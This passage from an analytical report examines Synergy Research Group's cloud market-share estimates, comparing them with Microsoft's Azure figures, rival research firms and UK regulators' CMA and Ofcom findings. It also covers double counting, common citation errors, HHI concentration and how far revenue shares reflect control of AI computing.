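These figures can be used to test Synergy's earlier estimates for Microsoft over the four quarters to June 2025. The market totals for the last three of those quarters come from later announcements. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* reported that the market grew by $29 billion between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, so it must have been about $90 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024. The totals for the first two quarters of 2025 can be calculated from Synergy's full-year total of $419 billion, reported in ICTbusiness' *GenAI Drove Q4 Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, and the $7.6 billion increase between the second and third quarters that CRN reported. The market shares are those Synergy announced at the time.

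| Quarter | Market total | Microsoft's share | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $83.8bn | 20% | $16.8bn |
| Q4 2024 | about $90bn | 21% | $18.9bn |
| Q1 2025 | about $94bn | 22% | $20.6bn |
| Q2 2025 | about $99bn | 20% | $19.9bn |
| Four quarters | about $367bn | – | about $76bn |

Synergy's estimates for Microsoft in the four quarters to June 2025 total about $76 billion, give or take $2 billion for rounding, which agrees well with Microsoft's figure of "over $75 billion" for Azure. The individual quarters fit less well. Microsoft's restated figures, which use a narrower definition, put Azure at about $20.7 billion in the June quarter and $51.9 billion in the three quarters before it. Synergy's estimates are $19.9 billion for the June quarter, 4% too low, and about $56.3 billion for the earlier three, 8% too high. The narrower definition accounts for only about three percentage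 points of the 8%.

Synergy therefore seems to have lowered its estimate of Azure at about the time Microsoft published the annual figure. If so, part of the fall in Microsoft's share from 22% to 20% was a correction rather than a real loss of share in that quarter.

Synergy's later estimates have been closer. On 30 July 2026, Synergy put Microsoft's market share for the second quarter at 20%, which implies revenue of between $28.0 billion and $29.4 billion. Five weeks later, Microsoft disclosed that Azure's revenue for the quarter was $29.4 billion. By then, however, analysts could estimate Azure's revenue by applying Microsoft's growth rates to the annual figure for fiscal 2025.

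### Rival estimates

The closest rival series comes from Omdia, a research firm whose cloud estimates used to appear under the name Canalys. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2025), Omdia counts IaaS, PaaS and a few related services that outside providers offer over the internet. Hosted private cloud does not appear in its definition. TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* reported Omdia's figures for the following quarter.

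Gartner and IDC publish shares of different markets. Gartner (2025) ranked providers by IaaS revenue alone, while IDC's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Revenues Grew 19.9% Year Over Year in 2023* (2024) included SaaS.

| Firm | What it counts | Period | Market size | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud | Q3 2025 | $106.9bn | 29% | 20% | 13% |
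| Omdia | IaaS, PaaS and related services | Q3 2025 | $102.6bn | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| Synergy | As above | Q4 2025 | $119.1bn | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Omdia | As above | Q4 2025 | $110.9bn | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| Gartner | IaaS only | 2024 | $171.8bn | 37.7% | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| IDC | IaaS, PaaS and SaaS | 2023 | $669.2bn | 12.4% | 16.8% | – |

Omdia and Synergy disagree most about Google. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's market share estimates imply revenue of $32.8 billion for Amazon and $22.6 billion for Microsoft, almost exactly what the two companies reported for AWS and Azure. Omdia seems to count all the revenue from both businesses, while Synergy leaves out a little of each.

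Omdia's 11% share for Google implies revenue of $11.3 billion, about $3.9 billion below what Google Cloud reported, while Synergy's figure was about $1.3 billion below. Both firms could see the same accounts, so they must disagree about how much of Google Cloud's revenue is infrastructure. Without a published figure for Workspace revenue, an outsider cannot tell which estimate is closer.

The two firms also differ on the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is 66% in Omdia's estimate and 63% in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025). Part of the difference probably comes from hosted private cloud, where the three companies are weaker.

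Amazon's lead is larger in Gartner's narrower market, which covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Amazon had 37.7% of that market in 2024, or $64.8 billion, against $41.1 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft's accounting may make its IaaS share look larger than it is, and Gartner does not say whether it corrects for this.

Microsoft ranks first when SaaS is included, because it sells far more finished software than AWS. IDC gave Microsoft 16.8% of this wider market in 2023, or about $112 billion, against $83 billion for AWS. IDC's figures are still consistent with Synergy's on infrastructure. IDC put IaaS and PaaS together at $256.7 billion. If all of AWS's $83 billion fell within those two categories, its share of them would be 32%, about the same as Synergy's figure for the third quarter of that year.

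Similarly, Amazon and Microsoft can each claim to be the largest cloud company, depending on whether the market includes SaaS. Microsoft reports revenue for Azure and for "Microsoft Cloud", which also includes Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365 and parts of LinkedIn. Microsoft Cloud revenue was $59.3 billion in the June quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, compared with $42.2 billion for AWS and $29.4 billion for Azure alone.

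### When one provider pays another

Synergy's ranking now includes AI companies that rent computing from other companies in the ranking. Their rent could be counted twice, which would inflate the market total. The same could happen with the rent that Snowflake pays. Suppose a customer pays a model company $100 for access to an AI model, and the model company pays a cloud provider $60 of that for servers. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $160, although the customer spent only $100.

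This kind of double counting also understates the share of the companies that own the servers. The cloud provider has 37.5% of the $160 market, but if an analyst subtracts the rent from the model company's revenue, the market is $100 and the cloud provider has 60%.

Dinsdale told Haranas that the top 20 providers now include Anthropic, OpenAI, Snowflake and the data and AI company Databricks, but his published comments do not make clear whether Synergy subtracts payments that providers make to each other.

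Synergy is probably not subtracting all of OpenAI's payments for Azure from Microsoft's revenue, though it could be subtracting them from OpenAI's. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026, ServerNews reported. Azure's revenue grew by $29.3 billion that year, so half would be nearly $15 billion, or about $3.7 billion a quarter on average, on top of what OpenAI already paid. But Synergy's figure for Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026 is at most $2.1 billion below Azure's reported revenue. Synergy could be subtracting all the payments from Microsoft's revenue only if OpenAI's spending on Azure has since fallen sharply or Stifel's estimate was far too high.

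The possible error is limited, because only revenue that Synergy credits to the AI and data companies can be counted twice in this way. Money that OpenAI raises from investors and spends on servers appears once, as the cloud provider's revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI, Snowflake and Databricks together had about 5% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. If they paid all of it to other providers and Synergy subtracted nothing, removing the duplicate revenue would raise the big three's combined share of the whole market from 61% to about 64%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because these companies also spend money on staff and other costs.

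## Who cites the figures, and what can they show about control of AI computing?

Policy papers and the trade press cite Synergy Research Group's free headline market shares, while regulators have bought its more detailed data. Synergy lists the US Federal Reserve Board and the Bank of England among the institutions that cite it, but it doesn't identify the papers in its releases. Two British regulators, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explained in detail how they used Synergy's UK figures to fill gaps in the revenue data they had collected from cloud companies.

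### How British regulators used the data

For its 2023 study, Ofcom needed each provider's share of UK spending on IaaS and PaaS, which Synergy's free releases do not give. It used data from Synergy and IDC to pick 11 companies and demanded their revenue figures. It could not practically demand figures from every cloud company, so it used Synergy and IDC data to estimate revenue for the rest of the market. It calculated the market total once with Synergy's data and once with IDC's, then used the average.

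The 11 companies reported about £5.9 billion for 2022, and Ofcom put the whole UK market at £7.0–7.5 billion. Estimates from Synergy and IDC therefore made up only about 16–21% of the total. If those estimates were off by a fifth, the total would change by only 3–4%. This limit on error doesn't apply to Synergy's own market shares, because Synergy has to estimate every company's revenue.

Ofcom found that Amazon and Microsoft had the largest shares, and it referred the market to the CMA for a full investigation. Amazon objected that, according to IDC, several smaller providers had increased their UK revenue significantly. Ofcom replied that smaller providers had grown more slowly than the big three and so had lost share. It estimated that the big three took 80–90% of the growth in UK revenue between 2019 and 2022.

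The CMA also started from company revenue and took the rest from Synergy and IDC. According to the CMA's *Cloud MI provisional decision report*, neither firm defined IaaS and PaaS as the CMA did. For IaaS, the CMA therefore removed some companies it thought did not belong, then averaged the two firms' estimates for each company both covered.

The table compares the regulators' results with Synergy's worldwide shares. The later CMA figures come from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the summary of its final decision. The regulators published ranges to protect confidential data.

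| Estimate | Area and period | What it counts | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | World, Q3 2022 | IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud | 34% | 21% | 11% |
| Ofcom | UK, 2022 | IaaS and PaaS | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Synergy | World, Q3 2024 | IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| CMA | UK and European Economic Area, 2024 | IaaS | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
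| CMA | UK and European Economic Area, 2024 | PaaS | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

Microsoft's position differs most between the worldwide and UK figures. Synergy put it 13 percentage points behind Amazon worldwide in 2022, but in the UK the gap was less than 10 points. A regulator that relied on the worldwide shares would have underestimated Microsoft's UK share and overestimated Google's.

The CMA's market boundaries also differ from Synergy's. The CMA treated private cloud as a separate product, while Synergy's worldwide total includes hosted private cloud. The CMA provisionally defined the market as Europe-wide because some customers need data centres nearby or under European law. Synergy's total also includes Alibaba, which none of the large customers the CMA asked named as a suitable alternative to their main provider.

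In July 2025, the CMA concluded, based in part on market shares, that competition was not working well. It also found that less than 1% of customers switched provider each year, partly because of the fees for moving data out of a cloud, and that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA recommended investigating whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on them.

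In March 2026, the CMA's board chose not to prioritise those investigations. It cited changes the two companies had made to data transfer fees and how well their services work with others, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The board had not abandoned the finding about market power, which the CMA repeats in *Actions on cloud and business software*.

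### European dependence on American providers

European policy papers use Synergy's shares to show how far Europe depends on foreign technology. In 2025, EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, wrote that American companies controlled two thirds of the global cloud infrastructure market, and put Amazon's share at 30%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Those are Synergy's shares of the whole market for the second quarter of 2025, and they add up to 63%.

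"Two thirds" is therefore too high for the three companies that EUISS listed, but slightly too low for American companies as a group. At the end of 2025, Oracle had another 3%, Salesforce 2% and IBM 2%, which brings the American total to about 70%. The phrase may have come from Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which EUISS also listed as a source. Draghi put three American companies at "over 65%" of the global market (Kroet, 2024, *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi*). His report came out before the 2024 reclassification, when Synergy still put the big three at 67%.

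Synergy's estimate for Europe is more useful for this question than its worldwide shares. According to ITPro's *US companies dominate the European cloud market*, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% because the market grew sixfold while their revenue only tripled. Their share has stayed at about 15% since 2022, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70%, according to TechRadar's *More data shows EU cloud companies are struggling to compete*.

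Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) cites the same 15% and notes that few public sources show how European providers are doing overall. More than 200 European companies offer cloud services, so their average share of the European market is below 0.1%.

### How citations go wrong

The most serious error is to present a share of public cloud as a share of the whole market. CRN reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67% of all enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services in the second quarter of 2026, but that was their share of public cloud. Their individual shares of the whole market, listed in the same article, add up to 63%. CRN's figure therefore overstates their combined revenue by 4% of a $143 billion market, or nearly $6 billion for the quarter.

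CRN had made the same mistake for the fourth quarter of 2025, when it reported 68% of total spending alongside shares that again add up to 63%. For the previous quarter, it had correctly reported 62% of the whole market. CRN's combined figures therefore show a rise of six percentage points in three months, when the actual rise was about one point.

Readers can catch this kind of error by adding up the individual shares, because rounding cannot explain a gap of four or five points. Lightwave's *Enterprise cloud market spending surpassed $143B in Q2* gave the correct figure of 63%.

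Loose rounding is a smaller problem. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* gives 63% directly below its headline. The gap of almost four percentage points equals about $3.9 billion for the quarter, roughly Alibaba's entire market share. Readers can also easily confuse the headline's two-thirds with the three companies' actual 67–68% share of public cloud.

### What a combined share hides

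A combined share doesn't show how revenue is divided among the big three. Three companies could have 61% of a market with one at 59% and the others at 1% each, or with each at about 20%. Competition would probably be very different in the two cases.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes this into account by adding up the squares of all the market shares, so that large companies count for more, as the CMA explains. For the big three alone, Synergy's shares of the whole market give:

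- Third quarter of 2025: 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410
- Third quarter of 2026: 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293

The sum of squares fell by 117 points, or 8.3%, while the combined share fell only from 63% to 61%, or by 3.2%. Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. These changes cancel out in the combined share but account for 78 points of the fall in the sum of squares. Microsoft's loss of one percentage point accounts for the other 39.

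Rounding did not cause the fall. Synergy put the combined share at 63% in 2025, so the unrounded shares must have added up to at least 62.5%, and their squares to at least 1,415. A year later, the squares could have added up to 1,355 at most.

A full HHI also includes the other providers. Haranas listed 18 of them with shares of 1–4% in the third quarter of 2026, and the squares of those shares add only about 65 points. The index for the whole worldwide market was therefore about 1,360. Treating all the other providers as one company with a 39% share would add 1,521 points instead of 65 and more than double the index. The CMA warned that its own HHI estimates and Amazon's were too high because both lumped some smaller firms together.

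Narrower markets can also be more concentrated than the index based on Synergy's worldwide shares suggests. In the CMA's European market for IaaS, for example, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% in 2024, which together would add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to that market's index.

### From cloud revenue to AI computing

Controlling AI computing can mean owning the chips or being able to use them. Synergy's market shares measure neither, because they count only sales to customers.

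Two companies can own the same number of AI chips and have very different cloud revenue. Suppose each owns 100,000 chips. One rents out all of them, while the other rents out 20,000 and uses the rest to train and run its own models. At the same prices, the first company has five times as much cloud revenue as the second. Google is partly like the second company, because it runs its own AI models and consumer products as well as renting out computing. Meta is an extreme case, with very large data centres and no place in the cloud ranking.

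Synergy's separate estimate of data centre capacity comes closer to measuring physical control. But it covers data centres of every kind and counts a megawatt used for email storage the same as one used for AI chips.

Revenue shares can also understate how much computing an AI company uses. OpenAI had about 1% of Synergy's market in the third quarter of 2026, which implies revenue of between $0.8 billion and $2.5 billion. But Stifel estimates that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone rose by an average of about $3.7 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI probably rents far more computing than its market share suggests. Microsoft or its suppliers own the chips that Microsoft rents to OpenAI, but OpenAI decides which models to train on them.

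### How much of the market is AI?

Synergy's headline total also combines AI with ordinary hosting, such as a shop's website or a company's database. Synergy reported that cloud services specific to generative AI grew by 165% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the whole market grew by 43%. These rates set an upper limit on the size of the AI part.

Suppose the market was worth 100 a year earlier and 143 now, and that AI services provided all the growth. If AI services were worth *x* a year earlier, then:

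1.65*x* = 43, and therefore *x* ≈ 26

AI services would have grown from 26 to 69, or about 48% of the new total. Their share could be higher only if the rest of the market shrank. If the rest grew by 20%, their share was about 29%. More than half of the spending behind the big three's 63% therefore went on services that were not specific to generative AI, and a company's share of those other services may differ a lot from its share of AI services.

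The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally defined infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to exclude computing on AI chips, which it calls "accelerated compute". Its final decision found that accelerated compute was not a substitute for ordinary IaaS and had few customers, mostly AI developers. The CMA could not remove all the AI revenue from the companies' figures, but understood the amounts to be small. Its market share figures for Amazon and Microsoft are therefore mainly evidence about ordinary cloud computing.

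Neoclouds had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter of 2026 but "a substantially larger share of AI-focused segments", according to Synergy Research Group, which did not say how much larger. The calculation above puts their share of AI services at roughly 10–17%, assuming that they sold only AI services and that AI services made up 29–48% of the market.

The 5% figure depends on which companies count as neoclouds. In 2025, Synergy Research Group expected neocloud revenue to exceed $23 billion that year, which would be about 5.5% of the cloud market. Neoclouds were growing much faster than the market, so their share should have been well above 5.5% by early 2026. The 2025 estimate included chatbot subscriptions and counted OpenAI as the largest neocloud, so the later 5% figure probably uses a narrower definition.

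Where providers have their headquarters also matters to a government that wants to regulate rented AI computing. A rule that applied only to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have covered 61% of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Adding Oracle, SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce, which are also American, raises the figure to 74%, although some spending may be counted twice. Including these five companies could increase coverage of AI computing by more than 13 percentage points, since CoreWeave mainly rents out AI chips. A rule for cloud providers would still miss the chips that companies such as Meta buy for their own use.
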